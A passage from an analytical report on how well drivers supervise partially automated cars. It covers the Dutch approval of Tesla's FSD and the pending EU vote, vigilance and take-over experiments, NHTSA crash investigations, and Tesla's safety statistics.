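RDW told Reuters that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics, and its own account of the approval mentions only European data. The misleading American figures therefore give little reason to reject RDW's conclusion, but they are a good reason to want independent checks of Tesla's European numbers. According to Reuters, Norway's road agency has told drivers in emails that Tesla claims more safety in its statistics than the data under review in Europe show.

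Outsiders cannot do those checks. RDW does not publish its test data because it believes they contain Tesla's trade secrets. Some confidentiality is normal in type approval, but here RDW is asking 26 other countries to accept an exemption, and drivers in those countries cannot see the evidence for equivalence.

### Tesla's dealings with RDW

On 7 October 2026 Reuters published an investigation of Tesla's correspondence with authorities in seven European countries. According to UA.News's account, a Tesla employee told RDW in November 2024 that Tesla's management considered it critically important to start vehicle testing by the end of that month. In April 2025 Tesla disputed a €365,000 bill for five months of work and said it would withhold payment until RDW accounted for each employee's hours. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how RDW could adjust or reduce its efforts.

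Tesla also wanted to submit its own test reports instead of having an RDW inspector present, and RDW proposed watching some of the tests remotely. RDW agreed to give Tesla advance notice of specific tests. When Tesla objected to a meeting about software updates, an RDW representative replied that the authority did not want to go too deeply into technical details and did not question the quality of the updates.

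Tesla spent about $30,000 to bring RDW staff to its engineering headquarters in California, according to Automotive World's *Tesla mired in year-long regulatory processes in EU FSD push*.

Playtech's summary of the investigation, *Tesla a făcut presiuni asupra autorităților europene pentru aprobarea conducerii automate* (2026), noted that none of this shows that the system is dangerous or the approval unlawful. Companies argue about bills, and RDW says that contact with manufacturers does not affect its independence or thoroughness. Advance notice probably matters little for a standard track test that any manufacturer can prepare for.

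The exchange about updates is harder to dismiss, because an update can change the intervention rate. Regulation 171 requires the maker to notify the authority of every modification to the approved type, but the authority may approve it without new tests. TechCentral.ie wrote, however, that a European authority tests every update before release. How closely an update is checked therefore depends largely on how much the authority chooses to investigate.

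### The speed margin and the other changes

Other regulators were less satisfied than RDW. *Exclusive-Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (Reuters, May 2026) describes emails in which several of them expressed marked scepticism about the technology and its claimed safety benefits. Speeding was a particular concern, because the European version let drivers set the car to exceed the posted limit by up to 50%. Sweden's Transport Administration wrote that the EU should not approve the system unless Tesla removed the ability to speed.

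This margin, or "speed offset", affects how well the driver can supervise the car as well as whether the car obeys the law. Suppose an obstacle appears 40 metres ahead in a 50 km/h zone, and the car brakes as hard as in the earlier lorry example. At 50 km/h, the driver has about 1.9 seconds to start braking before it is too late to stop. At 75 km/h, which the old margin allowed, the driver has about 0.4 seconds, too little for nearly anyone to react.

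Tesla agreed with Germany to cap the margin above the speed limit at 10%. At 55 km/h, the driver in the example has about 1.5 seconds. Jakobi (2026) reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the margin now also resets to zero each time the car starts. The reset may be meant to address another part of Regulation 171, which in its original version forbids manufacturers from letting drivers set a default margin above the limit. Tesla also introduced earlier attention warnings and required drivers to hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h.

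These changes should make the system safer, but they also mean that the EU committee is considering a different version from the one that RDW approved in April and that Dutch owners had driven by June. The older version's record probably understates the new version's safety if the stricter warnings work as intended, but nobody has yet published evidence that they do.

### The EU vote

Twelve EU countries now allow the system on the basis of the Dutch approval, according to Tesla Mag's *« Avec possibilité de vote »* (2026): the Netherlands, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and, since 19 November 2026, Italy. Some reports say twelve countries have followed the Dutch, but that figure appears to include the Netherlands itself.

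EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the Union's population. The committee discussed the case in June and October without voting. According to ecomento's *EU verschiebt Beratungen über Zulassung von Teslas Fahrassistenzsystem* (2026), the Commission then moved the next meeting from 1 December to 15 December, and the agenda allowed for a vote for the first time. As of 4 December, the committee had not voted.

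The twelve countries have only 28.6% of the EU's population, by Tesla Mag's calculation, and accepting the approval at home does not oblige them to vote for it in Brussels. Germany has said it supports EU approval. France had refused to accept the system in its earlier form, but its transport minister announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, as reported in Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The fourteen countries together have 62.4% of the population, so even if they all voted yes, Tesla would still need at least one more.

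France has asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system's performance on French roads. According to Jakobi, the Commission wrote that all parties still thought technical changes were needed before EU-wide approval, and the Dutch submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November.

If the Commission formally refuses authorisation, RDW must revoke its provisional approval six months later, and the Danish road authority expects the other national approvals to end with it. If the committee votes in favour, the Commission must still adopt the decision before Tesla can switch the system on across the Union.

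## Experiments on drivers who must watch and take over

A Level 2 driver has to notice mistakes in a machine that rarely makes them. Long before cars could steer themselves, psychologists doubted that people could do this sort of work. Norman Mackworth's watch-keeping experiments, published in 1950, tested how well people keep looking for a rare signal. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) cited them as evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens.

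Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automated a process because they thought the operator was unreliable, then asked the same operator to check the automation and handle whatever they had failed to automate. She called it "humanly impossible" to watch for unlikely faults, and thought an automatic alarm had to do the watching. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator who has seen it work for months will not check it carefully. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

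Bainbridge also doubted that a person who had only been watching could take over well. Manual skills fade without use, and it takes time to understand what a process is doing. Some plant operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. For faults that develop within seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

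The half-hour limit may not apply to cars. A driver has more to look at than someone watching a dial, and a Level 2 car may need correcting often enough to keep its driver alert. Testing this requires experiments with drivers, preferably drivers who do not know when the car will fail.

### A car that did not avoid the obstacle

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three such experiments with 106 drivers on a test track. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle in front then suddenly changed lanes, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. The automation did not react, so the driver had to. In two of the experiments, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

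The intervention rate was 72%. With only 76 drivers, the true share of drivers who would crash could plausibly be from about 19% to 39%. These figures also apply only to one sudden and fairly difficult event.

In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) re-examined the video of these 76 drivers to see what each did before the obstacle. A safety driver in the back seat simulated the automation using a second set of controls. The car travelled at up to 70 km/h. The obstacle was visible for a few seconds from about 200 metres away, then disappeared behind the vehicle in front and reappeared about 60 metres ahead. At the braking rate in the earlier lorry example, a car at 70 km/h stops in about 27 metres, so the driver had roughly 1.7 seconds to start braking. That is a short time but usually enough, and the driver could also steer around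 the obstacle.

All but one of the 76 drivers kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Of the 21 who crashed, none braked, about a third had no hand on the wheel at impact, and about half never began to steer.

The researchers had told the drivers to supervise continuously and given objects in the lane as an example of something the car might not handle. Sixty of the 76 drivers had heard this in a classroom session. Even so, 95% of those who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

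Pipkorn and colleagues suggest how this expectation could delay a driver's response. An obstacle appears to grow as a car approaches it, and a person driving by hand brakes or steers once it grows faster than they expected. A driver who expects the car to brake will wait longer, because the obstacle would also appear to grow in the moments before the automation braked. They may realise too late that the car is not responding.

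The drivers' ratings of their own trust fit this account. All 21 crashes happened among the 46 drivers who said they had highly trusted the automation to deal with the obstacle, and none among the 26 who reported low trust. But the drivers gave these ratings after the event, when those who had hit the car-shaped balloon had a reason to say they had trusted the automation. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association.

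They also tested whether requiring drivers to hold the wheel helps. Nine of the 30 drivers with that requirement crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without it, and the two groups began steering at about the same time. The groups were small enough that the study could have missed a fairly large effect in either direction, but the result doesn't support the idea that holding the wheel prepares a driver for an obstacle ahead.

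Drivers hit the car about as often as the garbage bag (8 of 30 compared with 13 of 46), which suggests that they did not hit the bag simply because they saw no need to swerve for it. A more serious concern is that every participant worked for Volvo, which also supplied the cars, as Pipkorn (2022) notes in *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*. None of them worked on automated driving, but they may have trusted the car more than other people would. They also knew they were in an experiment, on a track with no other traffic, and it is unclear whether that made them more careful or less.

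### How long drivers take to respond

Most researchers have measured take-over time instead of counting crashes. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Take-over time was the time from a take-over request or a critical event on the road to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies supplied 520 average times, one for each group or condition.

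The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. A car at 110 km/h covers 30.6 metres per second, so it travels about 83 metres before the driver does anything:

30.6 m/s × 2.72 s ≈ 83 m

If the driver then brakes as hard as in the lorry example, the car needs another 67 metres to stop, or 150 metres in all.

Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest average came from drivers who had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures how much the averages differ between experimental conditions. Individual drivers differ more, and the slowest are the most likely to crash.

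Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same experiments, which is the best way to tell what slows drivers down:

| Slower condition | Compared with | Average extra time | Extra distance at 110 km/h |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Holding a phone or other device | Not holding one | 1.33 s | 41 m |
| First take-over in the experiment | Second take-over | 1.00 s | 31 m |
| No take-over request | A request | 0.58 s | 18 m |
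| Looking at a hands-free task | No task | 0.29 s | 9 m |
| Request shown only on a display | Request with sound | 1.41 s | 43 m |
| Eyes closed | Alert, with no task | 1.19 s | 36 m |
| Traffic nearby | No traffic | 0.49 s | 15 m |

The last three rows are each based on five or fewer studies. Adding these delays to the 2.72-second mean would be wrong, because that mean already includes drivers in the slower conditions. The researchers found no clear effect of age.

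Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when they had more time available. They used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seating position, so a long take-over time can be a sign of care. Some fast responses were dangerous because the driver braked or swerved too hard.

### Why these times flatter Level 2 supervision

In the pooled data, the 62 average response times from Level 2 experiments had a mean of 2.14 seconds, compared with 2.80 seconds for higher levels. But drivers at the higher levels were more often busy with something else, and they usually had more time to respond, so they had less reason to be quick.

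The larger problem is that 486 of the 520 averages came from experiments with a take-over request. A driver who gets a request knows that something is wrong and that the car will not deal with it. On the road, a Level 2 driver often has to work out both without help. If the car fails to detect a problem, such as a lorry in the way, it cannot warn the driver.

Studies of take-over times also omit drivers who never respond, because these drivers have no take-over time. In Victor's experiment, about half of those who crashed neither steered nor braked. A study of take-over times would have left out these drivers, who were the worst supervisors, and its average would have looked better as a result. In most of the pooled studies, the same people also took part in more than one condition, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over.

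The pooled studies may have made drivers look worse than they are. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator may respond slowly because they know they can't get hurt. Zhang and colleagues also excluded studies in which drivers had to keep a hand on the wheel, as many Level 2 cars require.

The best evidence of what a warning does comes from Pipkorn's thesis, in which she repeated the obstacle test under different conditions. One group of drivers used simulated automation that let them do other things and alerted them to take over either 18 or 9 seconds before they would have hit the obstacle. None of them crashed. In this test, drivers who had been free to look away did better than drivers who had to watch the road, because the first group knew when they had to drive.

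Nobody crashed with adaptive cruise control either. These drivers had no take-over request, but they had been steering for the full half hour and presumably never expected the car to steer around anything. Drivers seem to be able to be ready for the obstacle either because the car warns them in time or because they have been driving. The supervisors in the first test had neither advantage. Pipkorn compared separate experiments, so differences between the participants may explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

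### Recent work on failures without a warning

Newer studies focus more on silent failures, in which the automation fails without warning. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) cites an experiment in which the car silently stopped keeping its lane. Drivers busy with another task responded more slowly and strayed out of the lane more. In another experiment, drivers braked later after a silent failure than when driving by hand.

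The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* supports the same conclusion. Drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when supervising the car than when driving it themselves, and they had less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most had acted before the hazard became urgent.

One possible remedy is to show drivers what the car is about to do, so that they rely less on guesswork. *From Awareness to Intent* cites evidence that projecting the car's planned path onto the windscreen improves take-overs in silent failures. But existing tests have used fairly simple hazards, and it is unclear how well drivers would read such a display in a busy street.

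In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied what happens once a driver intervenes. In a simulator, 24 drivers each made eight automated drives of under two minutes, and in every drive the car steered towards a motorcyclist without alerting the driver. The researchers had warned the drivers that the automation might cause collisions, so the experiment cannot show whether people become complacent after a long period without trouble.

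George and colleagues compared two ways of sharing the steering between driver and automation. In one, both applied force to the wheel all the time. In the other, the automation yielded when the driver pushed and resumed steering about a second after the driver stopped. The more the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers also said that resistance to their steering reduced their sense of control. The researchers call the evidence preliminary, and the participants were all aged 23 to 36 and recruited around one university. Still, struggling with the wheel delays a driver who has noticed a danger in time, and that driver may have no time to spare.

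### Whether driver monitoring solves the problem

Carmakers can reply that modern cars check whether their drivers are paying attention, and Europe makes such checks compulsory. In the experiments by Victor and colleagues, reminders effectively kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 28% still crashed. All 76 drivers received reminders if they looked away too long or too often, so the experiments show only that reminders were not enough, and more drivers might have crashed without them.

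Monitoring might also identify some risky drivers in advance. Pipkorn and colleagues report that 70% of the drivers who crashed had spent relatively little time looking at the road ahead during the previous half hour. A slow response to reminders was another sign of risk, and a camera system can record both. But a third sign was an unusually steady gaze at the centre of the road, which a simple camera check would classify as good behaviour.

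Some evidence supports stronger measures. In 2017, Llaneras, Cannon and Green tested a system that made drivers take the wheel if they ignored reminders to look at the road. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, more drivers then corrected the car when it drifted out of its lane without warning. The kind of failure may explain why holding the wheel seemed to help there but not in the obstacle test. A driver holding the wheel may feel it turn the wrong way and resist by reflex, but there is no such movement to feel when the car keeps going straight towards an obstacle.

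A lockout for repeated inattention should discourage people from reading or sleeping. It would have done little to help most of the drivers in the obstacle test, because they were looking at the road at the critical moment. Drivers can also deliberately defeat some monitoring systems.

Good supervision requires looking at the road, but to be ready to act, a driver must also understand that the car will not deal with the hazard. Drivers can also act before they are ready. Pipkorn had 30 drivers take over from simulated Level 3 automation on public roads. All responded within ten seconds, but it took up to 15 seconds before they watched the road as much as in manual driving. Some switched the automation off before looking ahead, perhaps because the request appeared on the instrument panel and drew their eyes there.

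A half-hour experiment on a test track cannot show what people do after weeks with a car. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, has studied how drivers behave with partial automation. Its *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports that two recent IIHS studies found that drivers do not always pay close attention, despite monitoring and reminders.

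### The IIHS safeguard ratings

In March 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its first ratings of how well partial automation systems guard against inattention and misuse. To earn a good rating, a system must, among other things, monitor the driver's gaze and hands and give escalating warnings of several kinds. Of the 14 systems tested, one was rated acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor, according to CollisionWeek's *IIHS Says First Partial Driving Automation Ratings Show Vehicle Manufacturers Have Work* (2024).

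Lexus Teammate was the only system rated acceptable. General Motors' Super Cruise and one version of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were rated marginal. PropertyCasualty360's *Most partially automated vehicles lack proper safeguards, IIHS reports* (2024) lists Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Beta) among the systems rated poor. Ford's BlueCruise was also rated poor, though the version approved in Europe may have different safeguards.

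IIHS (2024) said in its press release, *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, that many cars did not adequately check whether the driver was looking at the road or prepared to take control, and that many reminders came too late or were too weak. It added that at least one system did well in each category, so carmakers already knew how to fix the faults, in some cases with a software update. Tesla's two systems were running software from before its December 2023 recall. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how any of these cars performs now, but they show that carmakers sold partial automation widely before most of them had good safeguards.

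Even a good rating would not show that drivers intervene in time. IIHS rates the design of the safeguards, and its protocol calls for drivers to have their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it. Most of the drivers who crashed in the test-track experiments had their eyes on the road, and some also had their hands on the wheel or ready to grab it. IIHS describes partial automation as a convenience feature and says there is no evidence that it makes driving safer.

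Another approach is to give the driver more to do. The institute found that drivers were more inclined to take an active role if they could steer a little without switching the system off. That fits Pipkorn's result with adaptive cruise control, though being inclined to steer doesn't show that a driver would catch a sudden error.

Researchers including de Winter have tested a design that reverses the roles, in which the person drives, a camera monitors them for distraction, and the automation takes control only if needed. In a simulator study with 91 participants, some used versions of this design while others supervised automation in the usual way. Such a car would not depend on a person staying alert with nothing to do, but its owner would have to do the driving that buyers of partial automation pay to avoid.

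## How drivers supervise Tesla's systems on the road

The largest body of evidence on how people supervise a car after months of use comes from crashes in the United States, where Tesla owners have used two Level 2 systems, Autopilot and FSD, for years. Autopilot steers and controls speed within a lane, while FSD also responds to traffic lights and changes lanes.

Most of what outsiders know about these crashes comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which collects reports from carmakers and investigates suspected defects. Its investigators found that many drivers did nothing about a hazard they could have seen for several seconds. It is much harder to say how common such lapses are among all users of the systems.

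### Which crashes carmakers must report

Since 2021 NHTSA has required the makers of Level 2 systems to report serious crashes. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. A carmaker must report a crash if the system was on within the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*.

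Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* says the 2025 amendment "significantly eases" some reporting duties. NHTSA said it wanted to reduce the burden on companies and concentrate on safety-critical information. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule. Tesla was still filing reports in September.

The 30-second window is useful because, in an early group of crashes that NHTSA examined, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact on average. A rule that counted only systems still on at impact could have missed many of those crashes. But the window can also include crashes that the system did not cause. After a Tesla hit a house in Texas and killed a woman inside, federal accident investigators found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way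 down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

Outsiders can seldom make that distinction from the public reports. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla in Vineland, New Jersey, crossed a grass median and killed an oncoming driver. Tesla reported the system's status as "Verified Engaged", which means the car's data showed that Autopilot or FSD was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The company withheld the crash description and the software version as confidential business information. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* (2026) notes that the driver may have taken over before the car left the road.

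Tesla withheld the same details after a fatal crash in Naples, Florida, although it told NHTSA that it had video and data from the car's event recorder (UA.News, *Tesla confirms Autopilot or FSD activity during fatal crash in Florida*, 2026). *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two other cases, in which Teslas with driver assistance on were stopped in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons they had stopped. If the cars stopped by mistake, the drivers should have pressed the accelerator, but the public cannot tell whether they tried.

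The number of reports is rising. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reported a record 236 crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. *Tesla crashes into truck in Florida, three killed* (UA.News, 2026) gave a figure of 264 for September and a total of 4,669 since 2019, 69 of them fatal. Drivers may be covering more miles with the systems on, so the rise does not show that they are supervising less well. Some reports also appear late, such as one in the September filings about a crash that killed three people on 31 May.

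Comparing Tesla's total with other carmakers' would be unfair to Tesla, because its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while most of the other makers NHTSA questioned rely mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes.

### Drivers who did not brake for visible hazards

In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating Teslas that had hit parked police cars and fire engines. It reported the following year that, in the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven collisions for which it had more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although every car had registered hands on the steering wheel.

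The investigation, EA22002, grew to cover 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) excludes 377 of these because another vehicle was at fault, the evidence was unclear, or Autopilot was not fully on or was unrelated to the crash. In 211 of the remaining crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those 211 crashes were fatal.

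For 109 frontal crashes, the investigators could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The last column below is a rough calculation for a stationary hazard and a car travelling at 100 km/h that brakes as hard as in the earlier lorry example.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share | Time left to start braking and still stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
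| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 8 seconds or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 3 to 8 seconds |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 0 to 3 seconds |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | None |

In the 59 crashes with at least five seconds of visibility, the driver would have had three seconds or more to begin braking. The average response time in the pooled take-over experiments was 2.7 seconds, so most attentive drivers should have braked in time. The evidence is weaker for the other 50 crashes. Some of those drivers could not have stopped even if they were alert, though they could have swerved or slowed down before impact.

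NHTSA also had records of what the driver did in 135 crashes. In 82% of them the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. One second of hard braking takes only about 25 km/h off a car's speed.

Nearly all the Volvo employees in the test-track experiments were looking at the road, and they had less than two seconds to act. Many of the Tesla drivers had far longer to act, which suggests that they were not looking, although some may have seen the hazard and waited for the car to respond. NHTSA concluded that the drivers "were not sufficiently engaged in the driving task". They had still passed Tesla's own engagement checks, so those checks were evidently too easy.

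Other drivers made matters worse by intervening. In 111 crashes, the driver seems to have switched off the automatic steering without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, and the car drifted out of its lane. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

NHTSA partly blamed Tesla's design. When a driver tried to steer, Autopilot resisted and then switched off, while the other makers' systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. The agency thought Autopilot's response could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with a system that people could use almost anywhere.

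The remaining large group was 145 crashes in which the car lost traction, for instance on a wet road. The car usually left its lane almost immediately, and even an attentive driver might not have prevented the crash.

### The 2023 recall

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, accepting that Autopilot's controls might in some circumstances be insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. To fix this, a software update made the visual alerts more prominent and added checks when drivers used automatic steering away from major highways. Teslarati's *Tesla Autopilot investigation closed recall query opened* reported that drivers who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention would eventually lose access to the feature.

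NHTSA closed EA22002 in April 2024 because of the recall. Its closing document described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall update worked. Cars with the update had crashed, and NHTSA's own preliminary tests had raised concerns, according to Quartz. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

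All the figures on visible hazards and late braking come from before the update, when Tesla's cars had weaker warnings than the ones it sells now. But the update mainly added reminders and penalties, and more than a quarter of the drivers in the obstacle test crashed even though the car was set up to remind them.

### Red lights and oncoming lanes

On 7 October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into FSD's traffic violations, covering an estimated 2,882,566 cars. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people and killed nobody. By 3 December the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from Tesla and four media reports, according to *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (NHTSA, 2025).

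Most of the reports concern cars that entered a junction against a red light or moved into an oncoming lane. Tesla reported six red-light crashes, four of which caused injuries. At least some of these cars apparently stopped completely at the light, then drove off while it was still red. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there.

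If a car stops at a red light and then pulls away while the light is still red, the driver has very little time to intervene. Suppose the car accelerates gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and the crossing traffic is five metres ahead. The driver has about two seconds to realise what is happening and brake. They have just watched the car stop correctly, so they have good reason to relax, and they may at first assume that the light has changed.

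NHTSA is examining the system as well as the driver, including whether FSD can "forestall the driver's supervision" by doing something unexpected. Some owners complained that the car gave no warning before it acted, and in some cases it seems to have changed into an oncoming lane with little opportunity for the driver to intervene. Such errors lower the intervention rate even when the driver is fully attentive, so stricter camera monitoring would not help.

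For each crash, the agency asked Tesla to judge whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately. It also asked for a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including how the car classified the driver's attention and when the driver touched the controls. These timelines would be far more informative than the public crash reports if Tesla's logs are complete.

### Glare, fog and dust

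NHTSA's other FSD investigation concerns poor visibility and began in October 2024 with four crashes. In March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002), which typically precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

FSD relies on cameras, and glare or dust can blind them. Tesla has software that is supposed to detect this, and NHTSA (2026) is assessing whether it alerts drivers in time for them to respond. Tesla has released an update, but CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reported that it might have helped in only three of the nine crashes. Electrek wrote that Tesla may be under-reporting such crashes.

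NHTSA wrote in its letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), that the nine drivers may not have known that FSD could no longer detect hazards properly, or that they were responsible for intervening. A better alert could help with the first problem. The second is more worrying because the car's legal classification depends on the driver knowing about this responsibility.

The letter also states that in 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. In the pooled take-over experiments, drivers responded more slowly to requests without sound. Tesla may have had a sensible reason, for example that a frequent chime annoys drivers until they ignore it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reason and any supporting tests.

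NHTSA also asked Tesla to explain some of its public statements. When a driver asked on X whether he could text while using FSD, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Musk also shared a video of a driver who made espresso on the road, leaned his seat back out of reach of the wheel and said he thought he could take a nap. Tesla's website states in a footnote that FSD needs active supervision, but drivers are unlikely to take the footnote more seriously than Musk's posts.

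Tesla's answers were due by 12 August 2026. A Reuters report of 10 September, which CNA published as *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, described both FSD investigations but gave no outcome for either.

### Drivers who appear to be asleep

Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *43 водителя Tesla засняли спящими за рулём с включенным автопилотом* that NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, 17 of them from 2026, and 13 cases in which California drivers had received fines. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards with the cabin camera blocked or with drivers wearing hats or sunglasses.

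The videos are almost no evidence of how often drivers fall asleep, because people film and share what is unusual, some drivers may have been acting, and footage shot from outside the car usually doesn't show which system was on. But if even a few of the videos are genuine, some drivers slept long enough for a passing stranger to film them, even though a sleeping driver should be one of the easier things for a monitoring system to detect.

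Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into closed lanes on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, where police were dealing with an earlier fatal crash. Officers had marked the closure with cones and flares, and several emergency vehicles had their lights flashing. The Tesla hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, according to the California Highway Patrol's account in Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026).

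Nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was on when the car crashed. The main evidence is the driver's statement, and the Highway Patrol has not released the car's model or software version (Digital Trends, *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, 2026). The car's logs should settle the question. If FSD was on, it failed to respond to a brightly marked closure, and the monitoring failed to wake the driver or stop the car in time. If it was off, the crash was an ordinary case of a driver falling asleep.

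The same caution applies to a death nine days later, reported in Land Line's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' crashes pile up in California*. A Tesla killed a 71-year-old man crossing the same interstate on foot in Vallejo, and its driver also said that FSD was on.

### Tesla's safety figures and insurance records

Tesla responds that its systems make driving safer overall. In the slides for Swedish regulators described earlier, it claimed a sevenfold safety advantage over the average American driver. If that comparison were sound, a few hundred crash reports a month would be a poor reason to criticise the system.

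But Tesla had compared its own airbag crashes with a national rate that included milder ones. NHTSA noted that Tesla usually publishes the distance driven per "pyrotechnic deployment", meaning that the car set off an airbag, tightened the seat belts or raised the bonnet to protect a pedestrian. Tesla largely receives data only for such crashes. NHTSA's data give a rough idea of how much this matters, since airbags deployed in only 18% of the crashes that American police recorded in 2021.

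Suppose Tesla's cars crashed exactly as often as everyone else's. A company that compared its own airbag crashes with all police-reported crashes would find its cars 5.6 times safer:

1 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 5.6

On that assumption, a sevenfold advantage falls to about 1.3-fold. The correction is rough, because the national rate Tesla used may not have covered exactly the crashes that police recorded. Newer cars and easier roads could explain the remaining advantage.

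Tesla also misses some crashes because a car cannot report one if it has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna. NHTSA found crashes that happened with Autopilot on but that Tesla's cars had not reported to the company, and wrote that this makes the true crash rate uncertain.

Insurance claims offer a more independent check. Insurers hear about many minor collisions, and researchers can compare claims for the same model with and without partial automation. IIHS, the insurers' research group, sees no evidence of a safety benefit from partial automation.

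Insurance data are also limited because an insurer usually knows that a car has the feature but not whether it was on. If drivers use it for a fifth of their miles and it prevents a quarter of the crashes on those miles, total crashes fall by only 5%. Researchers could easily miss a difference that small, or confuse it with the effect of automatic emergency braking in the same cars. A lack of evidence from claims is therefore compatible with either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

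### What this reveals about the intervention rate

NHTSA's investigation establishes that drivers who satisfied the car's checks still failed to respond to hazards they had ample time to avoid, and that people died as a result. Its 82% figure is not the share of hazards that Autopilot drivers miss, because crash records leave out most of the drivers who braked in time.

Better mileage data would only partly help. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the miles driven each month in each mode since July 2024, so it may be able to calculate crashes per mile for FSD. In the harm-rate formula, that figure reflects the machine's error rate multiplied by the share of errors that drivers miss. If crashes per mile halve after an update, the machine may be making half as many errors, or it may be making a tenth as many while drivers miss five times as large a share of them. The safety record would be the same,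 but in the second case drivers would be much less prepared for any new kind of error in the next version.

To tell these apart, someone would have to count the crashes that drivers prevented. In its letter on poor visibility, NHTSA asks for Tesla's research on reaction times but not for a record of successful interventions. Tesla is best placed to produce one, since its cars can record the video and driver inputs needed for the replay and review described earlier.

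## Paid supervisors of self-driving cars, on board and remote

A company that tests self-driving cars can choose its supervisors, train them, limit their hours, film them at work and dismiss them, while a carmaker can do very little of this with the owners of its cars. Paid supervisors should therefore miss fewer of the car's mistakes than owners do, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two groups facing the same hazards. In the best-documented case of paid supervision, a trained operator in the driver's seat failed to prevent an Uber test car from killing Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

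### The Tempe crash, second by second

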